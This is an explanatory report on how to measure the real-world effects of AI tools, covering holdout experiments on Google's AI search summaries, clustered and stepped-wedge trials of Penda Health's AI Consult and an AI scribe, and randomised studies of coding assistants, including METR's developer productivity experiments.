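Radsch's claim that the summaries give users nothing is stronger than the evidence supports. Someone who gets an answer without opening a website may save a little time, and Agarwal told Seufert that a survey after two weeks might miss a small gain in convenience.

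In the AI Mode group, many people uninstalled the extension or found ways around it. Those who remained made 0.36 outbound clicks per search, compared with 0.53 in the control group, and rated their satisfaction 1.14 points lower. Agarwal and Sen treat these results as exploratory because the people who stayed were no longer a random sample. The people who disliked AI Mode most had probably left, so the true drop in satisfaction was probably larger.

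Two other results support the main finding. After the first two weeks, Agarwal and Sen swapped the treatments of the two main groups, and clicks again rose when the summaries disappeared, although only about 60% of participants had kept the extension. *Examining New Research* (Lazuk, 2026) describes a separate experiment by Wang, Gleason and colleagues with 1,100 participants. Removing both AI Overviews and AI Mode raised the share of searches that led to an outside website by 8.8 percentage points.

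Both experiments removed the summaries, so they could not detect any lasting change in how people search. Radsch counts the two-week period as a strength because participants had no time to form new habits. The short period helps isolate the immediate effect of the summaries but provides little evidence about the effect after several years. Sen told Seufert that the effect could shrink if people learn to scroll past the summaries, or grow if Google moves towards something like AI Mode.

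### Dilution

An effect that occurs only in some cases looks smaller when analysts average it over all cases:

average effect = share of cases affected × effect in those cases

In the April draft, summaries appeared on 42% of searches and reduced clicks on those searches from 0.61 to 0.38 per search. The expected effect across all searches is therefore 0.42 × (0.38 − 0.61), or about −0.10 clicks per search. The draft reports 0.52 clicks per search with summaries and 0.64 without, a difference of −0.12. The extra 0.02 comes from the small difference on searches without a summary. A 38% fall on the affected searches is therefore a fall of 15% to 19% overall. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi, 2026) estimated a similar loss, 15% of traffic to English Wikipedia articles, without random assignment.

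The larger figure matters more to a website that mostly answers factual questions, and the smaller one to someone interested in the web as a whole. The overall loss will grow if Google shows summaries more often. Another study, which used a selected set of queries, found summaries on 67% of searches. At that rate, the same effect per affected search would remove 0.15 clicks from the average search.

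Confusion between the two figures may explain part of the public dispute. Digiday quotes Liz Reid, Google's head of Search, as saying that outside studies wrongly suggest "dramatic declines in aggregate traffic". A 40% fall in clicks on some searches can amount to a smaller fall in aggregate. But total clicks could be stable, as Google says they have been, even if the summaries reduce them, because clicks might have risen without the summaries.

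Dilution also makes harm harder to detect. If the outcome is about equally variable in all searches, detecting an effect that occurs in 42% of them takes 5.7 times as many searches (1/0.42²) as it would if every search were affected. Analysing only the affected searches reduces this multiple to 2.4 (1/0.42). The reduction is much larger for rare events. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation in 1,000, and that advice raises the chance of a bad outcome by 50 percentage points, the average effect over all conversations is 0.05 percentage points.

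To analyse only the affected cases, researchers have to know which cases in the holdout would have been affected. A company can identify them by running the AI for holdout users without showing them the output. The AI must also not change which cases qualify. If a chatbot encourages people to ask more medical questions, for instance, the medical questions in the two groups are no longer comparable. The Google experiment showed little sign of this problem, as 43% of searches qualified for a summary in the control group and 41% did in the group whose summaries were hidden.

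### Objections to holdouts

Holdouts cost money because engineers must maintain the old version and some customers miss a feature that might earn revenue. The lost revenue is often small. If an AI feature raises revenue by 2%, withholding it from 1% of users costs about 0.02% of revenue. The engineering work is harder to justify if nobody has decided what to learn from the holdout. *SQR* (2018), a paper on online experiments, reports that most long-term holdouts end "without any learning". It recommends them only for a clear purpose, such as when users are likely to respond differently over time. Sigerson and colleagues are more positive, and report that even a few long experiments can show whether a company's short tests predict long-run results.

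It may also seem unfair to deny some people a useful tool. This objection is weak when nobody knows whether the tool helps, and in the homework example the pupils without the chatbot are better off. The objection is much stronger when the feature protects people, as in Facebook's experiment, where users went without some protections against low-quality content for two years. A company can decide in advance how much harm would end the holdout. It could also rotate users so that each spends only a short time without the feature, but then it could no longer measure long-run effects.

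Users who notice that they lack a feature may change their behaviour or leave. In the Google experiment, more than 95% of participants in the two main groups noticed no change or were unsure. Users would notice a missing chatbot more easily, and might switch to a competitor's. In the experiment Lazuk describes, assignment to AI Mode raised the use of rival search engines by 11.2 percentage points. A company can still compare everyone as originally assigned if it keeps recording outcomes for those who switch. Agarwal and Sen could not keep recording outcomes for people who uninstalled the extension, because it was their source of data.

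Panels recruited by outside researchers are small and unusual. Agarwal and Sen's participants were paid Americans on desktop computers, so the results may differ for phone users. In their plan for the experiment, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026), they aimed for about 1,500 people but calculated that 125 per group would be enough to detect a five-percentage-point change in clicks. The panel was therefore large enough for the main question, but Sen told Seufert that it was too small to study particular kinds of publisher. It would also probably miss rare harm to users. If a feature seriously harmed one user in 1,000, a group of 374 people would have a 69% chance of including nobody it harmed.

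## Randomising a rollout across sites and staff

A holdout works when a company can assign users one at a time. But many AI systems reach people through a professional who serves hundreds of them, or through software that a whole hospital shares. Penda Health, a private network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, had this problem with AI Consult. The tool uses a language model to check a clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal depending on how serious any problem is. A clinician who learns something from a red alert in the morning may apply it to an afternoon patient, even if the tool is off for that visit.

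Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) therefore randomised 103 clinicians instead of individual patients when they tested the tool in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. This is cluster randomisation, and each clinician's patients form a cluster. An earlier study of the same tool, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), suggests that the concern about learning was justified. The share of visits in which the first check produced a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool. It stayed between 45% and 50% among those without it, for whom the software recorded alerts but did not display them.

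Randomising whole clinics would also have stopped colleagues from passing on what they had learned from the AI, but there would have been only 16 units to randomise.

### What clustering costs

Patients who see the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes, so each extra patient adds less information than a patient of a new clinician would. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this similarity. It is the share of the total variation in the outcome that lies between clusters. With m patients in each cluster, the variance of the estimated effect is larger than in a trial that randomises individuals by a factor called the design effect:

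design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Clustering does not reduce the trial's precision if ρ is 0. If ρ is 1, all of a clinician's patients have the same outcome, so the trial has only as many independent observations as clinicians.

The Penda trial analysed 9,347 patients, or about 91 per clinician. With an assumed ρ of 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 90 × 0.01 = 1.9, so the trial provides as much information as one with roughly 4,900 independent patients (9,347 / 1.9). Agweyu and colleagues planned for a design effect of 1.5, which corresponds to a ρ of just under 0.006 and an effective sample size of about 6,200. If ρ were 0.05, the effective sample size would be about 1,700.

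Recruiting more clinicians helps more than recruiting more patients per clinician. With ρ at 0.01, doubling the number of clinicians would double the effective sample to about 9,800. Doubling the patients per clinician would raise it only to about 6,700, and with the same clinicians it could never exceed 10,300 (103 / 0.01), however many patients were added. If researchers ignored the clustering, their confidence interval would be about 27% too narrow, and they might mistake the influence of a few unusually good or bad clinicians for an effect of the AI.

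### Parallel and stepped-wedge trials

In a parallel cluster trial, some clusters get the AI and the others go without it over the same weeks. In a stepped-wedge trial, all clusters start without the AI and then get it in random order. The table shows a stepped-wedge trial with four sites and an AI that has no effect. The diagnostic error rate falls by one percentage point per period at every site for some other reason, such as a new training course.

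| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site A | No AI | AI | AI | AI | AI |
| Site B | No AI | No AI | AI | AI | AI |
| Site C | No AI | No AI | No AI | AI | AI |
| Site D | No AI | No AI | No AI | No AI | AI |
| Error rate at every site | 20% | 19% | 18% | 17% | 16% |

The average error rate is 19% in the ten cells without the AI and 17% in the ten with it, so in a simple comparison a useless tool would appear to reduce the error rate by two percentage points. In a parallel trial, the trend would affect both groups equally and cancel out. *Reflection on modern methods* (Hemming and Taljaard, 2020) describes the stepped-wedge trial as the only randomised design that deliberately creates a confounder, because treated observations come later than untreated ones.

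Analysts have to remove the trend with a statistical model. Kenny, Voldal and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials*, give the usual one:

Y_ijk = μ + β_j + δX_ij + α_i + ε_ijk

Y_ijk is the outcome of patient k at site i in period j, and μ is the starting level. β_j is the change that all sites share in period j, α_i is the lasting difference between site i and the others, and ε_ijk is the remaining variation. X_ij is 1 if the site has the AI and 0 otherwise, so δ is the effect of the AI. The model assumes that every site follows the same trend. Hemming and Taljaard consider this assumption particularly risky when a trial has only a few sites and they are very different. With many sites, the random order makes it unlikely that those with unusual trends all get the AI early.

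The model also assumes that the AI has its full effect immediately and that the effect never changes. Kenny and colleagues worked out what happens if the effect depends on how long a site has had the treatment. The estimate becomes a weighted sum of the effects in the first period of use, δ(1), the second, δ(2), and so on. Some of the weights can be negative. For the four sites above, their formula gives:

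estimate = 0.9δ(1) + 0.3δ(2) − 0.05δ(3) − 0.15δ(4)

These weights apply if lasting differences between sites account for half the variance in a site's average for one period, as they would with a ρ of 0.05 and 19 patients per site in each period. Suppose an AI raises the share of correct diagnoses by 1 point in its first period of use and has no effect in its second. As clinicians lose practice, it then lowers the share by 2 points in the third period and 4 points in the fourth. The average effect over the four periods is a loss of 1.25 points, but the model's estimate is a gain of 1.6 points.

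When the effect may change with length of use, analysts can estimate a separate effect for each length of use, though this makes the estimates less precise. *A Framework for Parametric Time-Varying Treatment Effects* (2026) reports calculations in which models that assumed an immediate effect were often wrong by more than 100% when the real effect was delayed or gradual. A software update to an AI system may also change the effect at all sites on the same date, however long each has used the system. Lee, Turner and Kenny (2024), in *Analysis of Stepped-Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials when treatment effects vary*, show that an estimate can have the wrong sign if the model allows the effect to change by length of use when it really changes by date, or vice versa.

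In a stepped-wedge trial, each site serves as its own comparison, so lasting differences between sites matter less than in a parallel trial, where a few unusual sites can easily end up in the same group. Managers may also agree more readily if their sites are all due to get the system. But every site has the AI by the time evidence about long use begins to arrive. In the example, only site A reaches a fourth period of use, and by then no site without the AI is left to compare it with. The organisation has also given everyone the system before it knows the result. A parallel trial leaves some sites without the AI throughout. Some managers will resist this, but the comparison can continue for as long as they agree to wait.

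Hemming and Taljaard prefer the parallel design whenever it is feasible. They accept a stepped wedge if, for example, equipment or training can reach only a few sites at a time and the rollout order would otherwise not be randomised. *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* adds that strong confidence in a treatment is a poor reason to choose the design for research, because that confidence removes the ethical justification for making some sites wait.

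### A stepped rollout of an AI scribe

*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) describes a stepped-wedge trial of an AI scribe at UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system. The scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the notes. UW Health could not practicably give it to everyone at once, according to *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations*. The researchers randomly assigned 66 clinicians to three waves, which got access in weeks 1, 7 and 13 of the 24-week trial. Because they randomised individual clinicians, each clinician, measured repeatedly, takes the place of a site in the model above.

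The trial's two main outcomes were burnout and professional fulfilment, both measured by surveys with five-point scales. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review, reports that the burnout score fell by 0.44 points (P < 0.001). Professional fulfilment rose by 0.14 points, but its P value of 0.04 was above the 0.025 threshold the team had set because it was testing two outcomes. Clinicians also spent about 22 fewer minutes a day (0.36 hours) on documentation, and that result held when the researchers removed the most extreme 0.5% of observations. An apparent fall in work outside normal hours was no longer statistically significant when they removed the top 3%.

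By chance, the last of the three waves had the least contented clinicians. Before the trial, they averaged 3.08 for fulfilment, against 3.66 and 3.56 in the other two waves, and they had the highest burnout. Comparing the waves directly in the first 12 weeks would therefore have made the scribe look more beneficial than it was. The analysis allowed each clinician a different starting level, which removes much of this difference. But if an unusually bad few months had lowered the last wave's first scores, those scores would have improved anyway, and the analysis cannot remove that improvement.

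The vendor could change the software without notice, so the researchers checked documentation and usage data over rolling two-week periods for sudden shifts. They found little sign that the effect on the main outcomes varied over time. But these outcomes concern clinicians, so they cannot show whether mistakes in the drafted notes harmed any patients.

Trials that move whole hospitals have far fewer units. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* describes a Korean trial of software that predicts cardiac arrest. The trial finished its rollout in March 2026, and its investigators expect to submit the first results in 2027. Its four hospitals can cross over in at most 24 different orders, so one hospital with an unusual trend could distort the result. Schedules can also slip. *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings*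 reports that a Brazilian public-sector trial of AI for reading chest X-rays had only 3 of its 13 centres ready a year after its formal activation.

### The Penda Health trial

Agweyu and colleagues used the parallel design to study clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics from 22 April to 16 July 2025. Clinical officers hold a three-year diploma and deliver much of Kenya's primary care. The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to have AI Consult, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the other 51 to use the same records system with the tool off. Officers could ignore the advice and received no incentive to follow it.

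| | Patients |
|---|---|
| Screened | 17,626 |
| Not eligible | −6,713 |
| Declined to take part | −322 |
| Saw an officer who had not consented | −570 |
| Saw officers from both groups | −306 |
| No link to a medical record | −13 |
| Saw several officers from the same group | −254 |
| Withdrew or could not be reached afterwards | −101 |
| Analysed | 9,347 |

Some of these exclusions matter for detecting harm. The researchers did not enrol patients who needed emergency stabilisation or immediate referral, for whom a wrong suggestion might be most dangerous. They also lost contact with 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the control group. These losses are small relative to the number of patients, but not relative to the roughly 100 treatment failures in each group. The researchers call their main analysis intention-to-treat, but leaving out patients who saw officers from both groups departs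 from that principle.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency or higher-level care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and two members of a panel of six Kenyan family physicians then judged each reported event. Neither the assistants nor the physicians knew which group the patient was in.

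| Outcome | With AI | Without AI | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Death or hospital admission | 14 patients | 17 patients | 0.77 (0.30 to 1.94) |
| Appropriate diagnosis in the notes | | | 1.74 (1.28 to 2.36) |
| Comprehensive notes | | | 1.68 (1.24 to 2.27) |
| Appropriate treatment plan | | | 1.71 (1.25 to 2.34) |
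| Patient identified as at risk of type 2 diabetes | 1,447 of 2,904 (50%) | 1,578 of 2,896 (54%) | 0.88 (0.78 to 0.98) |

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. An odds ratio below 1 means the event was less common with the AI, and for rare events it is close to the ratio of the two risks. The note ratings come from a sample of 2,000 visits. AI Consult clearly improved officers' notes, but the trial did not establish that it changed patient outcomes.

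The panel also reviewed the advice behind 1,000 red alerts. It rated 91.8% as mostly or entirely safe and appropriate, 4.0% as neutral, 3.1% as somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, and 1.1% as clearly unsafe or inappropriate. Unsafe advice harms a patient only if the clinician acts on it, and officers fully followed the advice in 19.5% of these cases and partly followed it in 57.3%.

Independent reviewers attributed none of the 33 serious adverse events (27 hospital admissions and 6 deaths) to the tool. Agweyu and colleagues call the tool safe in their abstract, but warn in their discussion that the trial was too small to detect rare severe harms. The interval for the odds ratio of death or hospital admission extends to 1.94, so the data are compatible with nearly double the odds.

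The lower rate of identifying diabetes risk is a possible side effect. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the model may have recognised patients who already had diabetes, so officers no longer listed them as merely at risk. The published figures neither confirm nor rule this out. Officers busy answering alerts may also have paid less attention to routine screening. Or the difference may be due to chance, since the researchers tested many secondary outcomes without correcting for the number of tests.

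### Why the raw rates and the adjusted ratio disagree

Treatment failure was slightly more common with the AI (raw odds ratio 1.08), but the adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 suggests fewer failures. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), republished from the American broadcaster NPR, reported the adjusted result as a "23% decrease in treatment failures", while the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gave the raw rates of 2.2% with the AI and 2.0% without it. Both said that the difference was not statistically significant.

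A likely explanation is that the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the AI and 401 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. Agweyu and colleagues did not publish failure rates for each clinic, so the rates below are invented, but the patient numbers are real.

| | Failure rate with AI | Failure rate without AI |
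|---|---|---|
| Zimmerman | 3.2% of 1,088 | 4.0% of 401 |
| Pipeline | 0.8% of 90 | 1.0% of 585 |
| Both clinics | 3.0% of 1,178 | 2.2% of 986 |

In this example the AI prevents a fifth of failures at each clinic, but the combined failure rate is higher with the AI because most of the patients treated with it attend the clinic where failures are more common. Confounding made surgery look worse for kidney stones in the same way, although in that case doctors chose the treatment. The imbalance here arose by chance, because the trial had only 103 units to randomise.

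The adjusted analysis allows for differences between clinics and between officers, so it relies largely on comparisons within the same clinic. It is the better estimate because an officer's clinic can affect patients' outcomes whether or not the officer has the AI, but it depends more on the statistical model. Adjusting for other characteristics, such as age and time of visit, changed the ratio to 0.72 (0.50 to 1.03). The estimates favoured the AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker support than it sounds because the model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average. In absolute terms, the adjusted result is 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients (13 fewer to 1 more).

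Researchers can reduce such imbalances before a trial begins. In its earlier study, Penda split the staff within each clinic. A parallel trial of AI scribes with 238 physicians, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), used constrained randomisation, which chooses at random from only the assignments that leave the groups similar on chosen characteristics, in this case burnout, time spent on notes and clinic days per week.

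### Better decisions without a measurable benefit to patients

The earlier Penda study ran from 30 January to 18 April 2025 in 15 clinics, with 57 clinicians who had AI Consult and 49 who did not. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits, although the two groups in their table add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which group each visit belonged to. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%).

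These are process measures, which describe how well staff did their work. On patient outcomes, the earlier study found little more than the later trial did. When Penda telephoned patients eight days after their visits, 3.8% of the AI group and 4.3% of the other group were not feeling better. The difference was not statistically significant, and data were missing for about 60% of patients. Staff filed seven patient safety reports in the AI group and five in the other group, with one death in each. Korom and colleagues found no case in which the tool's advice had caused the harm.

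The studies also tested somewhat different treatments. The 16% figure comes from the period after 1 March, when Penda was coaching clinicians who had the tool and showing them how often they left red alerts unresolved. In the month before, the reduction in diagnostic errors was 6%, with an interval that included zero, so coaching may explain part of the larger figure. OpenAI also funded the earlier study and helped to analyse it, whereas the Gates Foundation funded the trial and OpenAI had no part in its design or analysis.

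Even if the 16% fall in diagnostic errors is accurate, the effect on patients could be small, because many primary care patients have minor illnesses that get better whatever the clinician does. The fall corresponds to about 55 fewer visits with a diagnostic error per 1,000. If one in 20 of those errors would have caused a treatment failure within two weeks, the tool would prevent about 3 failures per 1,000 patients. That is well within the trial's interval, but the trial was sized to detect a fall of 10 per 1,000, from 2% to 1%. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's senior authors, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

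The process measures may also overstate the improvement in care. In both studies, physicians judged care from the written record, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more. By the end of the earlier study, the typical note was about 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it. A clinician who examined a patient properly but wrote little might be rated worse than one who did the same examination and recorded it.

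The trial may have understated the tool's effect for another reason. It began in the same network four days after the earlier study ended and reassigned the officers, so some of the control officers had probably used AI Consult for 11 weeks and kept some of what they learned. In the earlier notation, the trial would partly compare Y(on, on) with Y(on, off), which leaves out any lasting effect of past use, good or bad.

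Patient outcomes are also imperfect measures of care. Korom and colleagues found that patients who received inappropriate medication were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate medication (12.3%). Some patients may have wanted a drug they did not need and gone elsewhere for it when the clinician refused. A hospital or insurer that treated fewer visits elsewhere as proof of better care could therefore reward bad prescribing.

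Other medical AI has also performed well technically without improving clinical outcomes. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* reviewed 54 randomised trials and found that this happened often, although it judged 74% of the trials positive overall. In one trial, a system found many more potentially missing diagnoses than standard practice did, but clinicians accepted few of its alerts and later measures of quality did not improve.

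Process and outcome can improve together when the illness is serious and the right treatment is well established. *AI-based clinical decision support systems for antibiotic therapy in common adult infections* describes a stepped-wedge rollout of pneumonia decision support across 16 American hospitals. The share of antibiotic prescribing that followed guidelines rose from 83.5% to 90.2%, and the adjusted odds ratio for death within 30 days was 0.62 (0.49 to 0.79) among 6,848 patients. Better antibiotic choices alone seem unlikely to explain such a large fall in deaths. Some of the rest may be due to the system's advice on tests and on where to treat each patient, to imperfect adjustment for changes in care over time, or to both.

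## Running economic field experiments on AI at work

The Penda studies were field experiments in which clinicians treated their own patients in their usual clinics, and a wrong decision could hurt someone. Economists run similar experiments in offices, software teams and small businesses. In a laboratory experiment, by contrast, the researchers choose the task, and the answers usually have no consequences after the session ends.

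Laboratory tasks can suit AI unusually well. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) discusses an experiment that found a 56% speed-up when programmers used an AI assistant to write a very basic web server. The task came with automatic tests and probably resembled many examples in the model's training data. Most programmers instead spend their time changing large existing codebases, and other people have to approve their changes.

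Real work is harder to score. Several field studies have counted lines of code or completed tasks. Becker and colleagues point out that AI can raise both counts without anyone getting more done, because the code becomes wordier or people split one task into several.

### Choosing what to randomise

| What the researchers randomise | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | The same person works with and without the AI, so differences between people matter less | People can withhold tasks, or use what they learned from the AI on tasks without it |
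| Workers | Each person can build habits around the AI | Workers differ greatly, so the study needs many of them |
| Firms | The outcome can be revenue or profit, and a firm can reorganise around the AI | Firms' results vary enormously |

Employers can rarely force staff to use an AI assistant, and they may struggle to stop others from using it. They can still run what economists call an encouragement design, which randomises something that makes use more likely, such as an invitation, a licence or a training session.

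Suppose a company invites a random half of its support agents to use an AI assistant. Of those invited, 45% use it. Of those not invited, 5% find a way to use it anyway. The agents fall into three types, although the company can't tell which type most of them are:

| Type of agent | Share of agents | Complaints resolved per day if not invited | Complaints resolved per day if invited |
|---|---|---|---|
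| Uses the assistant either way | 5% | 30 | 30 |
| Uses it only if invited | 40% | 24 | 22 |
| Never uses it | 55% | 20 | 20 |
| Average | | 22.1 | 21.3 |

The intention-to-treat effect is the difference between the two averages, a loss of 0.8 complaints a day. The invitation changed nothing for the first and last types, so the whole loss must come from the 40% who use the assistant only if invited. Statisticians call these people compliers, and the effect on them is:

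effect on compliers = intention-to-treat effect / (uptake if invited − uptake if not invited)

Here it is −0.8 / (0.45 − 0.05), or −2 complaints a day. A manager who compared invited agents who used the assistant (22.9 complaints a day) with invited agents who didn't (20) would again have missed the harm because of selection bias.

A company deciding whether to offer the assistant needs the intention-to-treat effect. A company worried about harm also needs the effect on compliers, since a small average loss may reflect a large loss among the people who use the assistant. Neither effect can be used to predict what would happen if the assistant were compulsory.

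The division is valid only if the invitation affects output solely through use of the assistant and discourages nobody from using it. A training session could violate the first condition by teaching people useful skills unrelated to the AI. Low uptake also dilutes the effect, as searches without a summary did in the Google experiment. Matching the precision of a trial with full compliance would take about 6.25 times as many agents (1 / 0.4²).

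### Three company trials of a coding assistant

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analysed three trials of GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested code as a programmer typed. The companies ran the trials to decide whether to adopt the tool, and shared the data afterwards. Two of the researchers work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

The main outcome was the number of pull requests a developer completed each week. A pull request is a batch of code changes a developer submits for colleagues to review. The 95% intervals below are calculated from the published standard errors.

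| | Microsoft | Accenture | Unnamed electronics manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | September 2022 to April 2023 | July to December 2023 | September to October 2023 |
| Developers | 1,746 | 320 | 3,054 |
| Random element | An emailed invitation | An emailed invitation, with training and encouragement from managers | The date of each team's invitation |
| Uptake | 8.5% after two weeks, 42.5% after reminders in February 2023 | Just over 60% within two months | Roughly 60% to 70% in the end |
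| Effect on compliers' pull requests | +27.4% (2.1 to 52.6) | +17.9% (−18.8 to 54.6) | +54.0% (−29.5 to 137.6) |

Cui and colleagues excluded people who were not software developers, and a few others, which left 1,521 developers at Microsoft and 4,867 across all three trials. Their combined estimate is a 26.1% increase (5.9% to 46.3%). They weighted each trial by 1 divided by its squared standard error, which gives Microsoft about 64% of the weight, Accenture 30% and the manufacturer 6%. The manufacturer's trial had the most developers, but it got the least weight because every team had access within six weeks.

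Uptake was also a problem at Microsoft. In the first weeks, 8.5% of the invited group and 0.5% of the control group had Copilot, so even a 26% effect on compliers would have raised the invited group's average by only about 2%. Reminders raised uptake, but Microsoft soon ended the trial early because developers in the control group had heard about such tools and wanted one. Cui and colleagues therefore gave more weight to weeks in which uptake differed more between the groups.

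The weighting can change the estimated effect a great deal. Microsoft's invitation raised the share of reviewers who approved a pull request by 3.8%. The estimated effect on compliers was 24% without the weighting and 9.9% with it.

The trials also measured whether quality fell. At Accenture, the share of builds (attempts to turn code into a working program) that succeeded fell by 17.4% (3.4% to 31.4%), while the number of builds rose by 92%. Developers may have been accepting suggestions and running them to see if they worked. Microsoft's developers showed no clear fall in build success. The Accenture result could be a real side effect that depends on the workplace, or a chance result in a trial of 320 people. A company that read only the Microsoft results would have had no reason to check for a fall in build success.

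Accenture abandoned another trial after layoffs hit 42% of the participants. The company had no usage data for it, so Cui and colleagues made assumptions about who had used Copilot. They estimated a 39% fall in pull requests, with a standard error of 37 percentage points. Including this trial lowers the combined estimate to 21.3% (1.9% to 40.8%).

Cui and colleagues argue that a company's norms keep the size of a pull request fairly stable. Becker and colleagues are less confident, because AI might lead people to submit smaller pieces of work. The approval rates at Microsoft are some evidence that quality didn't fall, but they don't show whether each pull request contained as much work as before.

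### METR's first experiment with developers

Becker and colleagues at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, avoided this problem by fixing the tasks before deciding which ones could use AI. They recruited 16 experienced programmers, who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years, and paid them $150 an hour. Each programmer listed real tasks that needed doing, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw then decided whether the programmer could use AI for each task.

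The 246 tasks took two hours on average. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. The effect was the percentage change in working time:

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI disallowed) − 1

The analysis used the programmers' predictions to allow for differences in difficulty between tasks. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI allowed (2% to 39%). A task that would have taken an hour without AI took about 71 minutes, but the programmers thought it had taken about 48. Economists had predicted a time saving of 39%, and machine learning researchers had predicted 38%.

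The slowdown is an intention-to-treat effect, since the programmers could ignore the AI whenever they liked. They kept using it even though it slowed them down, either because they misjudged its effect or because they preferred working that way. A survey of users would therefore not have revealed the slowdown, and neither would the benchmarks on which these models had done well.

The random draw also let researchers measure how AI changes the amount of code programmers write. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, reports that ten of the programmers added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when AI was allowed. A study that used lines of code as its outcome might have reported a large gain from AI.

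The experiment was small, and the programmers reported their own working times. They knew their projects extremely well, so an assistant had less to add. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence that five contributed. They did not conclude that AI slows programmers in general, and the models they tested are now long out of date.

### The second experiment and the problem of refusal

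METR began a larger experiment in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, describe the results from more than 800 tasks:

| Group | Change in task time with AI allowed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second experiment, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
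| Second experiment, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR considered the new estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Taken at face value, the estimates suggested that AI had gone from slowing developers down to perhaps speeding them up a little.

| Problem | Likely error in the estimated speed-up |
|---|---|
| Some developers refused to join because they would have to do half their tasks without AI | Too small, because the study lacks the people who expect most from AI |
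| Between 30% and 50% of developers withheld some tasks they did not want to do without AI | Too small, because the study lacks the tasks on which AI helps most |
| METR cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour | Probably too small, because keen AI users had less reason to accept the conditions |
| Some developers were less likely to finish tasks when they could not use AI | Probably too small, if they gave up on the slowest tasks |
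| Some developers ran AI agents while working on something else | Unclear: too small if they counted time spent on other work, too large if they missed time spent supervising the agent |
| The quality of the finished work sometimes differed with AI | Unclear, because more thorough work takes longer and careless work is quicker |

Tasks that participants withhold from an experiment can badly distort the result. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI, and AI would save 5% of the time on six of them and 50% on the other four. If the developer submits only the first six, even a perfectly randomised experiment will show a saving of 5%, while the saving across all ten is 23%. Randomisation makes the comparison fair only for the tasks in the study.

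METR concluded that the results were probably a lower bound on the speed-up for these developers. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026), an outside analyst, examined how much the selection might have affected the results. TFD found a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour. The overall estimate rose to 20% when TFD assumed that half the tasks and developers were missing, and that the speed-up for those was about as large as the highest observed estimates.

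TFD presents this as a rough exercise, and the missing tasks may lie well outside the observed range. One developer told METR that he avoided submitting tasks that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in 2.

Refusal also makes it harder to detect harm. People who refuse to work without AI may be the ones who rely on it most, and so the most exposed to side effects such as loss of skill. An experiment that can't recruit them may underestimate both the benefit and the harm.

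### METR's redesigns and later studies

METR proposed six approaches. Shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to work without AI for a while. Giving everyone the same fixed task would stop them from withholding tasks, but would make the experiment less realistic. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would also make developers less selective about which tasks they submit, but METR expected more of them to refuse to take part and the estimates to be less precise. The other three proposals were to study existing records of AI use, to improve surveys and to test how well AI agents complete tasks alone.

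METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (late November 2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active work to make a model-training script run faster. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, both from Anthropic. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8x speed-up.

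Nobody in the pilot had to give up AI, which removes the main reason for refusing to take part. But the pilot estimates only the difference between two models, so it cannot detect a harm common to both. The tests comparing successive homework chatbots had the same limitation.

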